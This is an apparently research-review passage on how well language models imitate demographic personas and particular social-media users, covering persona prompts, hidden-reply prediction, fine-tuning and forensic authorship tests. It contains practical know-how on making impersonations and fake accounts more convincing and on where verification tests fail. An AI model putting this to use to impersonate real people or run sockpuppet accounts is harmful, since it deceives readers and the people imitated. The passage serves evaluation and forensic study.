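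Llama 3's success with Generation Z seems to fit less well, since the label appears to have produced something like the members' own style. But members of r/teenagers write under their group's name, and Malik and colleagues suggest that models may have learned their idea of a persona from similar text. Conservatives also have their own forums, yet their persona was among the most exaggerated in Cheng and colleagues' test. Both results could be explained if people mention their own group mainly when it is the subject. A conservative who writes "as a conservative", for example, is usually talking about politics. The label would then call up text that discusses the group, whoever wrote it. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different models and measures.

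A label may also affect traits that the prompt doesn't mention. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described users who liked or disliked risk and then asked models which of two phone cases the user would choose, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The answer changed with the attitude to risk. That is reasonable when the prompt doesn't mention colour, because the model has to guess. The researchers then told five open-weight models that the user had no consistent colour preference. Across 477 invented scenarios, covering colour and one other pair of traits, the choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38–76% of cases, depending on the model. The shift was almost always in the same direction as when the prompt left the preference out. When the prompt stated a definite preference, at most 3.6% of cases shifted that much.

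The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, so they had not overlooked the instruction. Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the step where a model weighs the options and draws on the persona description again. Blocking that step removed 72–88% of the unwanted shift, but also weakened the trait's intended effect on decisions about risk.

This result comes from choices between two options and may not hold for comments. If it does, telling a model that the caretaker has no particular feelings about money would do little to stop him complaining about it, and giving him a definite opinion, such as being glad of the charge, would work better.

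### Richer personas and matched populations

One natural objection is that a single label makes a poor persona. A model told only that someone is Hispanic, and nothing about their job, pets or opinions, has nothing else to write about. In early trials for *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) noticed that prompts with one demographic trait overemphasised it, so they combined each trait with an occupation and interests.

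Extra detail helps less if a model invents it. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) showed 54 laypeople ten persona descriptions by design researchers and ten by GPT-4o. The participants could largely tell them apart. They found the GPT-4o descriptions more informative and consistent, but noted that these tended to follow stereotypes. A persona can therefore already be a caricature before a model uses it to write comments.

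PersonaFactory, the project that encountered the watchmakers, deals with this by assigning jobs independently of country. Its bank holds 743,010 invented people. Each has a background layer with details such as age, education and occupation, and a style layer with separate entries for features such as capitals, punctuation, typing errors and emoji. The researchers used the personas to rewrite questions that people had put to chatbots, and another model judged whether each result showed the persona's style. On 800 test questions, it did in 69.2% of rewrites made with the full profile of about 280 words, 43.5% of those made with a shorter profile in the format of SynthPAI, and 5.5% of those made with a one-line description.

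More style instructions therefore produce more of the requested style, but not necessarily more realism. The rewritten messages contained more emoji and other marks of casual typing than real users' messages do. Personas who write at length made the text longer, but terse ones barely shortened it. The models also derived each persona's style from its age, education and native language, so a stereotype removed from a persona's job could reappear in its spelling. Doan and colleagues say they do not claim that the personas show how members of any group actually communicate. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which an explicit style guide matched demographic groups less closely than naming the group did.

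Another approach starts from real people and then corrects the mix. This is still unusual: in their review of 63 persona studies, Batzner and colleagues found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had a model summarise the posts of real Reddit, Twitter and blog authors. After a quality check they had more than 160,000 personas. Models then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of a million people. Each persona received a weight:

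weight = (share of people who answer this way) / (share of personas who answer this way)

If 10% of real people score as shy and anxious but only 2% of the personas do, each shy and anxious persona gets a weight of 5. The researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights. They then drew 5,000 of these, favouring personas whose answers were close to those of real people.

On that questionnaire, the matched personas had 38–50% less error than the best rival set, depending on the model. On three other questionnaires, which were a fairer test because they weren't used in the matching, the average error was 33% lower than the best rival's. But the error of the unmatched personas, taken straight from the summaries, was already 29% lower, so most of the improvement seems to have come from starting with real people's posts rather than from correcting the mix. The personas still differed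 somewhat from real people in every case.

The same system can also adapt a persona to a particular group, and in one of its published examples the group label again led it to add views that were not in the original. The original persona was a married man of 25 who was saving for a house and valued work-life balance. Adapted to Germany, he became Markus from Munich, who supports welfare policies and environmental volunteering and puts collective well-being above individualism.

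Hu and colleagues show that basing personas on real people makes the personas' questionnaire answers more lifelike. They did not test writing style, so matched personas may still produce comments that sound alike.

### The persona and the model underneath

The underlying model can affect the text more than the persona does. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran simulated social networks in which agents wrote posts and commented on one another's. Each network had 20, 30 or 40 agents, divided evenly among two, three or four open-weight models. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each consisted of an agent's name, biography and up to five earlier posts. The researchers rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models.

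They then trained a classifier on the 145,090 resulting posts and comments. It identified the right model out of five for 92% of the texts (guessing would give 20%) and the right persona out of 43 for 33% (guessing would give 2.3%), so the personas clearly affected the writing. To compare the effects of model and persona more directly, the researchers averaged the writing of each model-persona pairing and looked for the most similar other pairing. In 92% of cases, it was the same model with a different persona.

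Some of the models' habits are easy to recognise. Zhipu's GLM-4 often used phrases such as "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures", whichever persona it was given. An operator who runs a hundred fake accounts on one model would probably give them all the same habits. The SynthPAI users showed a similar pattern, repeatedly remarking that their professions weren't "immune" to bias.

The model also affected how much attention an agent received. In networks with four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. With two models, the figures were 10.2% and 8.6%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted 1.42 times its fair share of comments, while Mistral's Magistral Small discouraged other agents from commenting. The effect came from what the models wrote, since the choice of model explained almost nothing more once the researchers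 accounted for the content of the posts.

The readers were other models, so the results don't show what people would find engaging. The personas also described AI agents, whose voices may be less distinct than people's. Personas built from human accounts might affect the text more.

### Whether a persona lasts

The evidence so far concerns short texts. In a longer exchange, a model may lose its persona, as the assistant models that played users in *Flipping the Dialogue* often did. The formula for a mixture of possible speakers suggests one reason. As an exchange grows, the persona description makes up less of the context and the model's own earlier messages make up more. If those messages sound like an assistant, the next one is more likely to sound like an assistant too. By the same logic, early messages that fit the persona well could help the model maintain it.

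Designers of simulations try to prevent the loss by repeating the persona. In Roytburg and Ippolito's networks, every turn began with the agent's profile, a summary of its recent activity and a one-line reminder of its voice. An agent took about 30 turns in a typical run, and its persona remained partly recognisable. However, the 33% figure combines early and late texts, so it does not measure whether the voice faded.

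Staying in character is easier in social-media comments than in a long conversation, because each comment can be a separate request with the full persona at the top. But an account's facts also have to stay consistent. If the caretaker mentions two grown-up daughters in March, he can't be childless in June, so the software has to store such details and include them in later prompts, as Roytburg and Ippolito's software did with each agent's recent activity.

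### Income and class

Batzner and colleagues found that persona studies rarely specify income or class, and few of these experiments address either. Malik and colleagues' ten professions include lawyers, doctors, nurses and chefs, but no cleaners, drivers or shop workers. Cheng and colleagues did not vary income, and PersonaFactory's profiles record occupation and education but not earnings. Truong and colleagues included people who had not finished high school, but they used their personas to reword test questions and do not claim that the wording matches how such people write.

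SynthPAI did give its users incomes, but without real comments for comparison it says little about how richer and poorer people write.

None of these studies shows whether a model given the persona of the 58-year-old caretaker on a low income would write as such men do. Results for other groups suggest that the model would mention his job and lack of money too often. Cheng and colleagues' findings on topics suggest that it would do so less under a post about a £4 parking charge than in a general discussion of personal finance.

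## Experiments on individuals: predicting a real user's reply

Comparing a model's comments with those of a real group can only show whether they are typical of that group. With a real user's account, researchers can test more directly whether the model can imitate a particular person. They hide one of the user's replies, have the model write its own, and compare the two. For example, if the caretaker has answered 30 posts in the town forum, the model can see the first 29 exchanges and the thirtieth post, but not his thirtieth answer.

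Schwager and colleagues call this task Conditioned Comment Prediction. They took English and German replies from X, and Luxembourgish comments from the website of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. For each language, they set aside 3,800 users for fine-tuning and another 650 for testing. They took up to 30 replies from each user and hid the last one. The three models (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral) were small, with about 8 billion parameters each.

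The researchers compared four conditions for Llama in English, giving it the new post alone or with a biography of the user, the user's history, or both. A much larger model inferred the biography, which covered the user's basic details, language, worldview and online behaviour. The history appeared as earlier turns of a chat, as though Llama had written the user's replies itself.

| What Llama received | Distance before fine-tuning | Length before | Distance after fine-tuning | Length after |
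|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 0.615 | 4.4 | 0.418 | 1.0 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 4.9 | 0.407 | 0.9 |
| History | 0.428 | 1.1 | 0.399 | 1.1 |
| Biography and history | 0.420 | 1.1 | 0.397 | 1.0 |

The distances are average embedding distances from the real replies, and the lengths are multiples of the real replies' length.

Before fine-tuning, the history was far more useful than the biography. A biography alone brought the replies closer in meaning to the real ones, but they were 4.9 times too long, which was worse than with no persona. Adding a biography to the history made little difference.

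Fine-tuning almost closed the gaps between prompts. Given only the post, the fine-tuned model had a distance of 0.418, about the same as the original model with both a biography and a history. Adding a biography and a history lowered the fine-tuned model's distance by only 0.021, or 5%. The model had been fine-tuned on other people's replies, so it had no information about the test users when given only the post. Much of the history's benefit to the original model must therefore have come from general information about how people reply on X.

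### One reply, before and after

In one published example, the post said July was the hottest month ever recorded, according to NASA. The real user replied "LOL". Llama, prompted with both the biography and the history, wrote "By a landslide in the land of make believe" before fine-tuning (a distance of 0.26 from the real reply) and "LOL the Moon???" afterwards (0.13).

Nothing in the post invites ridicule, so the model probably picked up the user's scorn from the biography or the history. The first reply has the right attitude and is arguably the better joke, but it spells out what the user expressed in three letters. The second is nearly as short as the real reply and starts with the same word, but it adds a remark about the Moon that makes little sense. Fine-tuning clearly improved the reply's form here, but halving the distance doesn't mean the model understood the user twice as well.

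Fine-tuning worked better on the user who had turned against Skittles. That user wrote "Never really liked Skittles. Now I know why. Pathetic", and the fine-tuned model wrote "Now I know why I never liked them". The distance between the two replies was 0.08.

### What examples teach that a description leaves out

A biography might describe the caretaker as brief and sarcastic, but "brief" could mean four words or forty. His past replies show how much he usually writes, whether he uses full stops and how often he gives a reason. They also make a short answer the natural continuation of the chat. Without those replies, an instruction-tuned model reverts to the long answers it learned to give as an assistant.

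Examples also show opinions on particular subjects. The caretaker's complaint last month about commuters blocking his road is a strong hint about what he thinks of parking charges, which would be hard to guess from "left-leaning". Whoever writes the biography has to guess which of these details will matter later, because most of them won't fit in it.

Fine-tuning on thousands of other users' replies can teach a model the usual format of a reply, so the user's history is no longer needed for that. This can't teach the model one person's opinions, which may be why a history still helped slightly after fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found a similar division when they trained a small Qwen model to imitate Reddit users and people chatting with AI assistants. A summary of the user worked about as well as a history for making replies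 seem human, but less well for reproducing what the user had said.

### How much history a model needs

Llama needed about five past exchanges before its replies settled at a realistic length. The fine-tuned version wrote replies of roughly the right length without any past exchanges. Its word overlap with the real replies kept rising up to 29 exchanges, the most that Schwager and colleagues tried, with no clear sign of levelling off. The scores for the longest histories are less reliable because fewer users had them.

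*PsyMemBehav* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that more history can also make predictions worse. Its dataset covers 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, with about 950 recorded actions each. For each new thread, a search program picked the user's past actions that shared the most words with the thread. Both models trained in the study did best with five of these actions and worse with more.

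The two findings may be compatible. Schwager and colleagues used each person's latest replies regardless of subject, so if the model had to predict a reply about parking, the twentieth example could be the first on that subject. Zhang and colleagues used a search, which puts the most relevant material first, so each further item is likely to be less useful. They also gave their models a profile with 41 descriptors, which may have covered some of what a longer history would have shown.

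The fine-tuned Llama did fairly well without any information about the user, so a model of the user's community might be almost as good as a model of the user. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) built community models by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter IBM model on replies from 112 forums about city life and well-being. They grouped users in five ways, including by forum and by the content of their comments, and named the community in the prompt.

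Grouping users by forum made the replies easiest to assign to the right community. A classifier choosing among ten communities scored 0.262, where chance would give about 0.1. But these replies resembled real text the least, scoring 0.079 on a measure where 1 means indistinguishable from real text. Grouping users by content made the replies harder to assign (0.132) but closer to real text (0.205). The most recognisable imitation was not the most accurate, as with caricature in demographic personas. Ghaffari and colleagues leave the comparison with models of individual users to future work.

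### When fine-tuning improves only the form

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made the replies more realistic in length but moved them further from the real ones in meaning. Ministral's replies went from three times too long to within 8% of the right length. But their average distance in meaning from the real replies rose from 0.583 to 0.597, and Llama's rose from 0.579 to 0.605. In German, the lengths also improved, but the distances barely changed.

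Fine-tuning trains a model to predict each next word of the real comments. The comments' length, opening words and stock phrases recur across thousands of examples, so a model can learn these without following the argument. But each comment makes a different point, and predicting it requires understanding both the article and the user's earlier comments. Schwager and colleagues suspect that the models' Luxembourgish was too weak for this, so the models learned the form of the comments but lost some of the meaning.

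The decline also appeared when the researchers measured distance with a program built for Luxembourgish, so it is probably not a measurement error. Training one model on all three languages at once didn't help. But the Luxembourgish comments differed from the others in more than language, since they came from a moderated news site and responded to whole articles.

Fine-tuning can have similar effects in English. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on YouTube comments, book reviews, Reddit advice and other writing by real people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models copied users' tone well, but their replies were too long and often expressed the opposite of the user's opinion. The models received a short profile of each user instead of a history, which may have made opinions harder to predict.

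### Recognising a user's reply and writing one

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise a user's real reply. Its social-media test covered 2,000 users of a Chinese microblogging service, with an average of 15 past posts each. The model saw a new post and four real replies, and had to pick the one by the target user. The other three were by people responding to similar posts. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

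In a second test, the model wrote its own reply. GPT-5 then judged which reply best suited the user, choosing from the model's reply and the same three replies by other people. GPT-5 also rated from 1 to 5 how closely each generated reply matched the user's real one in opinion, logic and style.

| Model | Picked the user's reply | Its own reply won | Closeness to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
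| GPT-3.5 | 34.9% | 26.0% | 2.57 |
| GPT-5 | 46.9% | 38.7% | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 37.5% | 2.67 |

The newer models were much better at recognising a user's reply, but the replies they wrote were hardly any closer to the real ones than GPT-3.5's. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it rated its own replies in the GPT-5 row. However, in a sample of 50, its choices agreed with human annotators' almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

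People also find it hard to predict a user's reply. On 50 of the multiple-choice questions, three annotators averaged 64%, and their majority vote was right on 33. GPT-5 was right on 30, which is too close to show who is better. These results probably overstate how predictable people are, because Du and colleagues selected questions in which the real reply fitted the user's history better than the alternatives did.

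The models scored higher on private-style messages from Telegram, where Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real message 84.4% of the time. But GPT-5 wrote the wrong options for that test, so a model could have succeeded partly by spotting the one message written by a person.

### GPT-4 as a voter in 2016

*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) applied the hidden-reply design to two rival Reddit forums from the 2016 US election. The sample was 387 users from the forum for Donald Trump's supporters and 100 from the forum for Hillary Clinton's. GPT-4 received a user's comments from 2015 and a 2016 thread with that user's closing comment removed, and had to write the missing comment as the user. The real users had written 5,488 such comments in the Trump forum and 5,220 in the Clinton forum.

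The imitations almost never opposed the forum's candidate, even though 22.3% of the user histories in Trump's forum and 11.0% of those in Clinton's did. When the researchers replaced the history with a single invented comment attacking the candidate, fewer than 30% of the generated comments opposed the candidate. When the invented comment supported the candidate, more than half of the generated comments did too.

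The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training as a helpful assistant makes it less likely to disagree, the same tendency that SynthPAI tried to counter. An operator would therefore have found it easier to make GPT-4 support the majority view in a forum than argue against it.

The evidence has some problems. GPT-4 also labelled the comments as for or against a candidate. One of the generated comments includes the phrase "we need Trump back" and praise for his record in office, although he had not yet been president in 2016. It is also unclear how much the real histories helped, because prompts with a real history and prompts with no history generally produced the closest matches to each user's real comments.

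In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested another old model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, on hidden comments from Reddit's science forum. It made a different mistake, writing with less joy and more anger than the real users. It matched whether a comment was a statement or a question about 91% of the time, but reproduced only about 61% of the emotions that were clearly present. Showing it the replies that followed the hidden comment didn't help with emotions, although those replies might have revealed how the comment came across.

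### Is one hidden reply a fair target?

The same person might have answered the same post differently on another day, so even an excellent imitation can score badly. Suppose the caretaker would defend the parking charge 70% of the time and make a joke about it otherwise. Suppose also that two replies of the same kind are 0.2 apart and two of different kinds are 0.6 apart. A perfect imitation varies just as he does, so it produces the same kind of reply as the hidden one with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Its average distance is:

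0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.368

A model that defended the charge every time would average 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.32. The repetitive imitation would score better.

Schwager and colleagues had only one reply from each user to each post, so they couldn't measure how much a user's replies to the same post would vary. Their best score, 0.397, could be close to the highest possible score or far from it. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, because every condition was scored against the same 650 hidden replies.

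Wu and colleagues also make this objection, noting that a user who disagrees might write either "bad idea" or "not a good start". They had a model judge whether a generated reply shared the real reply's stance, emotions and main points, whatever the wording. Even so, their original Qwen model averaged only 9.5 out of 100 across six kinds of writing, and their best trained model averaged 13.2. The method still relies on one real reply, so a generated reply gets no credit for a different opinion that the user might also have expressed.

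Another solution is to compare many texts at once. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) had models write sets of posts for 383 real Twitter users. It matched each generated post with the most similar of the user's real posts, and each real post with the most similar generated one. The second comparison reveals when a model repeats itself, because many real posts then have no close match. But the posts were not replies to anything in particular, so this method can't show whether a model can predict how someone would respond to a given post.

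Wang and colleagues trained a model to write replies the user could have written, rather than to reproduce what the user actually said. During training, a judge model saw the user's history and two replies, one real and one generated, and rated which was more likely to be real. The researchers then asked 360 people to make the same choice. On Reddit, people did no better than guessing. They picked the generated reply as the real one 50% of the time, compared with 41% when it came from a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

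However, a version trained to match the content of the hidden reply scored 52% on Reddit, which is not a significant difference. The readers also found the Reddit replies hard to judge. More importantly, this test can miss a serious mistake about what the caretaker believes, because a stranger who has read a few of his posts may accept either opinion about parking from him.

The target user is the best judge of whether a generated reply resembles their own. Wu and colleagues asked 111 people to describe their values and ways of communicating, write a reply to a Reddit post, and then rate three generated replies for similarity to their own. The best model averaged 6.5 out of 10 and received the highest rating from 41.4% of participants (an even split would give each model about 33%). But because participants had just written their own replies, each was comparing the imitations with a single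 reply.

Some projects avoid the problem by not testing individuals. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), which simulates discussions in five European languages, mainly measures whether the agents as a group behave like the human population. That may be enough for studying public debate, but a model could pass this test while predicting every individual's behavior incorrectly.

### Small models and large ones

Most of the fine-tuning results above come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which researchers can train cheaply. Schwager and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the largest commercial models. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 in English, and after fine-tuning, the distance improved slightly with size, from 0.420 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.408 at 8 billion. That range is too narrow to predict how a model many times larger would perform.

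Zhang and colleagues tested much stronger models on users whose data they had kept out of training. Each model saw a thread and had to predict which post or comment the user responded to, whether the user commented, liked or reposted, and what any comment said. Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared the generated comments with the real ones on seven qualities, including meaning, stance, style and naturalness.

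| Model | Average comment score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 35.6 |
| The same, after training | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 44.3 |
| The same, after training | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3 |

The larger Qwen model scored higher both before and after training, so the 8-billion-parameter results probably understate how well models can do this. Training on other users' behaviour raised scores more than the larger size did, and it put the 27-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as GPT-5, which suggests that general improvements in commercial models do not automatically make them better at imitating individuals. GPT-5.4 did best on stance, at 69.3, and worst on meaning and style, at about 45 each.

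People who scored 150 of the cases gave nearly the same average as Gemini 3 Flash, but the study doesn't report how often they agreed on individual comments. The data also included only occasions when a user did something, so the models never had to predict that someone would read a post and say nothing.

None of these studies fine-tuned a model as capable as GPT-5.4 on users' comments. If fine-tuning helped such a model as much as it helped Qwen3.5, its replies would be considerably closer to real users' replies than any reported here.

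## Authorship tests: does the imitation match the target's writing style?

A model might correctly predict that the caretaker supports the parking charge and still phrase the reply in a way he never would. Authorship tests measure how closely the writing resembles his, whatever opinion it expresses. Linguists developed them for disputed texts such as threatening letters. Besides authorship verification, the tests include authorship attribution, which picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. Researchers test an imitation by treating it as the disputed text and checking whether the method attributes it to the target.

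Authorship tests look for habits that an imitator may miss. A forger can easily notice and copy a favourite punctuation mark, for example, but may not notice how the writer uses it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie in 2012 and spent almost three years emailing her family and friends in her name. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his emails from hers because the couple put semicolons to different grammatical uses.

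### Passing and failing a threshold

Gupta and Ishihara measured distances with LUAR, a program trained on Reddit comments to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. For Amazon reviews, an imitation passes if its distance from the target's reviews is below 0.265, a cutoff between the average distances for reviews by the same author (0.197) and by different authors (0.371). An imitation can therefore pass at 0.25 despite being further from the target's reviews than the target's own reviews usually are, and it can fail at 0.30 even though most strangers' reviews would be further away.

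The researchers tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026, so the newest models may do better. They chose the 100 reviewers who wrote most consistently. Each model read three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a type of product that those reviews did not cover. A simple prompt asked the model to learn the person's style. A detailed prompt told it to match the sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy sentences or phrases.

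| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 3% | 0% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro passed with any regularity. On average, the other models' reviews differed from the target's about as much as a different person's would, or more. The detailed prompt helped Gemini a little and made Grok much worse. In an earlier experiment with 50 Amazon reviewers, *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime* (Thompson and Ishihara, 2025) found that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 also struggled.

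### Copying mistaken for style

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara counted the sentences in the generated reviews that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. Gemini produced 743 with the simple prompt and 690 with the detailed one, even though the detailed prompt forbade copying. No other model produced more than 47. When the researchers compared three of each person's own reviews with another three, they found only 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

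They also measured partial copying with the Jaccard score:

J = (three-word sequences in both sentences) / (three-word sequences in either sentence)

One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The two sentences contain ten different three-word sequences and share five of them, so the score is 0.5. The researchers averaged the highest score for each reviewer. The average was above 0.9 for Gemini with both prompts, compared with 0.33 between a person's own reviews.

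An embedding distance can't distinguish a habit that a model has learned from a sentence that it has copied, because the copied sentence already has the target's style. Gemini's pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it could write as someone on a subject that person had never discussed. The scores for individual authors also support this conclusion. Gemini's text was closer to an author's style when it shared more words with that author's samples, and no other model showed this pattern. Gupta and Ishihara did not rerun the test without the copied sentences, which would have shown how much real imitation remained.

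*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) compared methods on Reddit text. The method labelled "Simple" scored highest for similarity of style, but the paper treats high word overlap as a fault, and with a Llama model this method had an overlap score of 0.59, while no other method exceeded 0.11.

People repeat themselves, so a good imitation should repeat some of the target's phrases. Most of the models reused fewer phrases from the samples than the reviewers reused from their own work. A forger might not mind copying, but an investigator can search the target's old posts for the same sentences.

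### Which writers are easier to imitate

Writers who were more consistent were easier to imitate. For five of the six models, how much a person's reviews varied correlated clearly with how far the imitation was from them (about 0.37 to 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). An unusual style made no reliable difference. Someone who writes the same way everywhere may therefore be easier to impersonate than someone whose style is striking but changes.

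This correlation may be partly geometric, because if a person's reviews are scattered, no single text can be close to all of them, however good the imitation. The result also suggests that most people would be harder to imitate than these 100 reviewers, so the pass rates are probably too high for people in general. Samples by the same reviewer were on average only 0.131 apart, well below the usual 0.197 for one author.

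### News and emails against blogs and Reddit

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of writing by 400 people: news articles, emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and personal blogs. A model summarised one of a person's texts. Another model then had to write the text in that person's style, using the summary and five other samples of their writing.

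The researchers tested the imitations in four ways. A verification model compared each imitation with the original text. An attribution model listed the five most likely authors. A style profile, built from features such as word categories and sentence patterns, measured whether the imitation was closer to the target's writing than to anyone else's. A commercial detector, GPTZero, checked whether a person had written the text. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all now old models.

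| Result | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: same author | 96% | 95% | 68% | 19% |
| Attribution: target in top five | 90% | 69% | 35% | 44% |
| Style profile: closest to target | 60% | 72% | 72% | 83% |
| Detector: written by a person | 9% | 37% | 11% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people's news articles and emails but struggle with informal writing. The verification results seem to support this strongly. But the researchers also ran some of the models without any samples of the target's writing, and those results make the difference much less impressive. These are the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

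| Type of text | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% |
| Reddit | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% |

Gemini passed as a particular journalist 94% of the time without having seen any of that journalist's articles. It can't have been imitating the journalist's style, so the verification model must have relied heavily on something else, most likely subject matter, since each imitation covered the same events as the article it was compared with. Journalists also tend to have their own subjects, which would help the attribution model. The improvement from adding samples is better evidence of imitation. On verification, that improvement was no larger for emails than for Reddit or blogs, though the email score had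 less room to rise.

The style profiles contradict the verification results for blogs. The profiles placed 83% of imitations closest to the right person, about the same as the bloggers' real posts (82%). The models evidently reproduced the features that the profiles count, but not whatever the verification model had learned to recognise. More samples would probably not have closed the gap, because the scores barely changed between two samples and ten.

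In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) ran a similar experiment with 50 bloggers and found that the imitations did not even resemble human writing. Using LUAR on pools of five posts, the average distance was 0.24 between a blogger's own posts and 0.37 between two different bloggers' posts. Imitations by Alibaba's Qwen 3 were about 0.5 from the target, whether the model received sample posts, a written style profile or statistics about the blogger's style, and 0.52 when it received no information about the blogger. The samples did affect the writing, since LUAR matched generated posts that had the same target very accurately (an AUC of 0.92), but the results were variations on Qwen's own style and were not close to the bloggers'.

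The imitations did better when a model judged them. The model listed five distinctive traits for each blogger and checked the posts for them. It found 54% of the traits in posts that Qwen had written from a style profile, but only 43% in the bloggers' real posts. Sawant points out that this test is circular, because a model had also written the style profiles by picking out the bloggers' most noticeable features. Qwen then used those features more than the bloggers themselves did.

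### Why the studies disagree

Zeng and Nini tested imitations against six established verification methods from forensic research. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and chose the best. They then expressed each result as a likelihood ratio, the standard way to weigh forensic evidence:

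LR = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)

Suppose a score occurs in 10% of comparisons between texts by the same author and in 40% of comparisons between texts by different authors. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, so the score supports different authorship by a factor of four.

The great majority of the ratios correctly favoured a different author. This evidence was strongest for the tweets and weakest for the emails, and no prompt was consistently better than the others. One method, AdHominem, gave mostly inconclusive results.

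According to Gupta and Ishihara, Alperin and colleagues (2025) found that more strategic attacks could seriously mislead verification systems, with up to 78% of impersonation attempts succeeding. This is compatible with Zeng and Nini's finding if success depends on effort, because they limit their conclusion to beginners who rely on prompts alone. A model trained for the task may also do better than a prompted one. In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to rewrite text in a given author's style from a handful of examples. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a combined score for style and meaning, but that score doesn't measure whether the system could fool a forensic test.

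The choice of test matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues and Zeng and Nini both had GPT-4o imitate Enron emails. Wang and colleagues' imitations passed their verification test 96% of the time, but Zeng and Nini's methods mostly rejected theirs. Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with an email about the same thing. Zeng and Nini started from a third person's text, and three of their six methods replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels, leaving only small words, punctuation and sentence structure to compare. The imitations did much worse when shared subject matter could not make them resemble the target's emails.

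Even when a test correctly rejects an imitation, the reason may have little to do with the target's style. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for real emails by other employees, so LUAR must have wrongly accepted at least two in five of those real emails. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than the target's, because people reuse words and constructions more than the model does. They suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine-written text. If so, a future model that wrote more like people in general might pass more often without being better at imitating individuals.

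### Short comments

Most of this evidence comes from texts of several hundred words. Even for tweets, Zeng and Nini combined many into each sample of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which they compared with 2,000 tokens of the target's known tweets. The caretaker's real reply about the parking charge was much shorter, at nine words.

In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) measured how the accuracy of authorship verification depends on text length, using human texts in ten languages. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly accepted different-author pairs at the same rate as it wrongly rejected same-author pairs. The best methods' error rate was 10.4% for texts of up to ten tokens and 4.8% for texts of more than 500. The 10.4% seems surprisingly low, and one likely reason is that many of the different-author pairs were easy to tell apart because the texts were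 in different languages or of different kinds. It would be harder to distinguish two people who both post in English on the same town forum.

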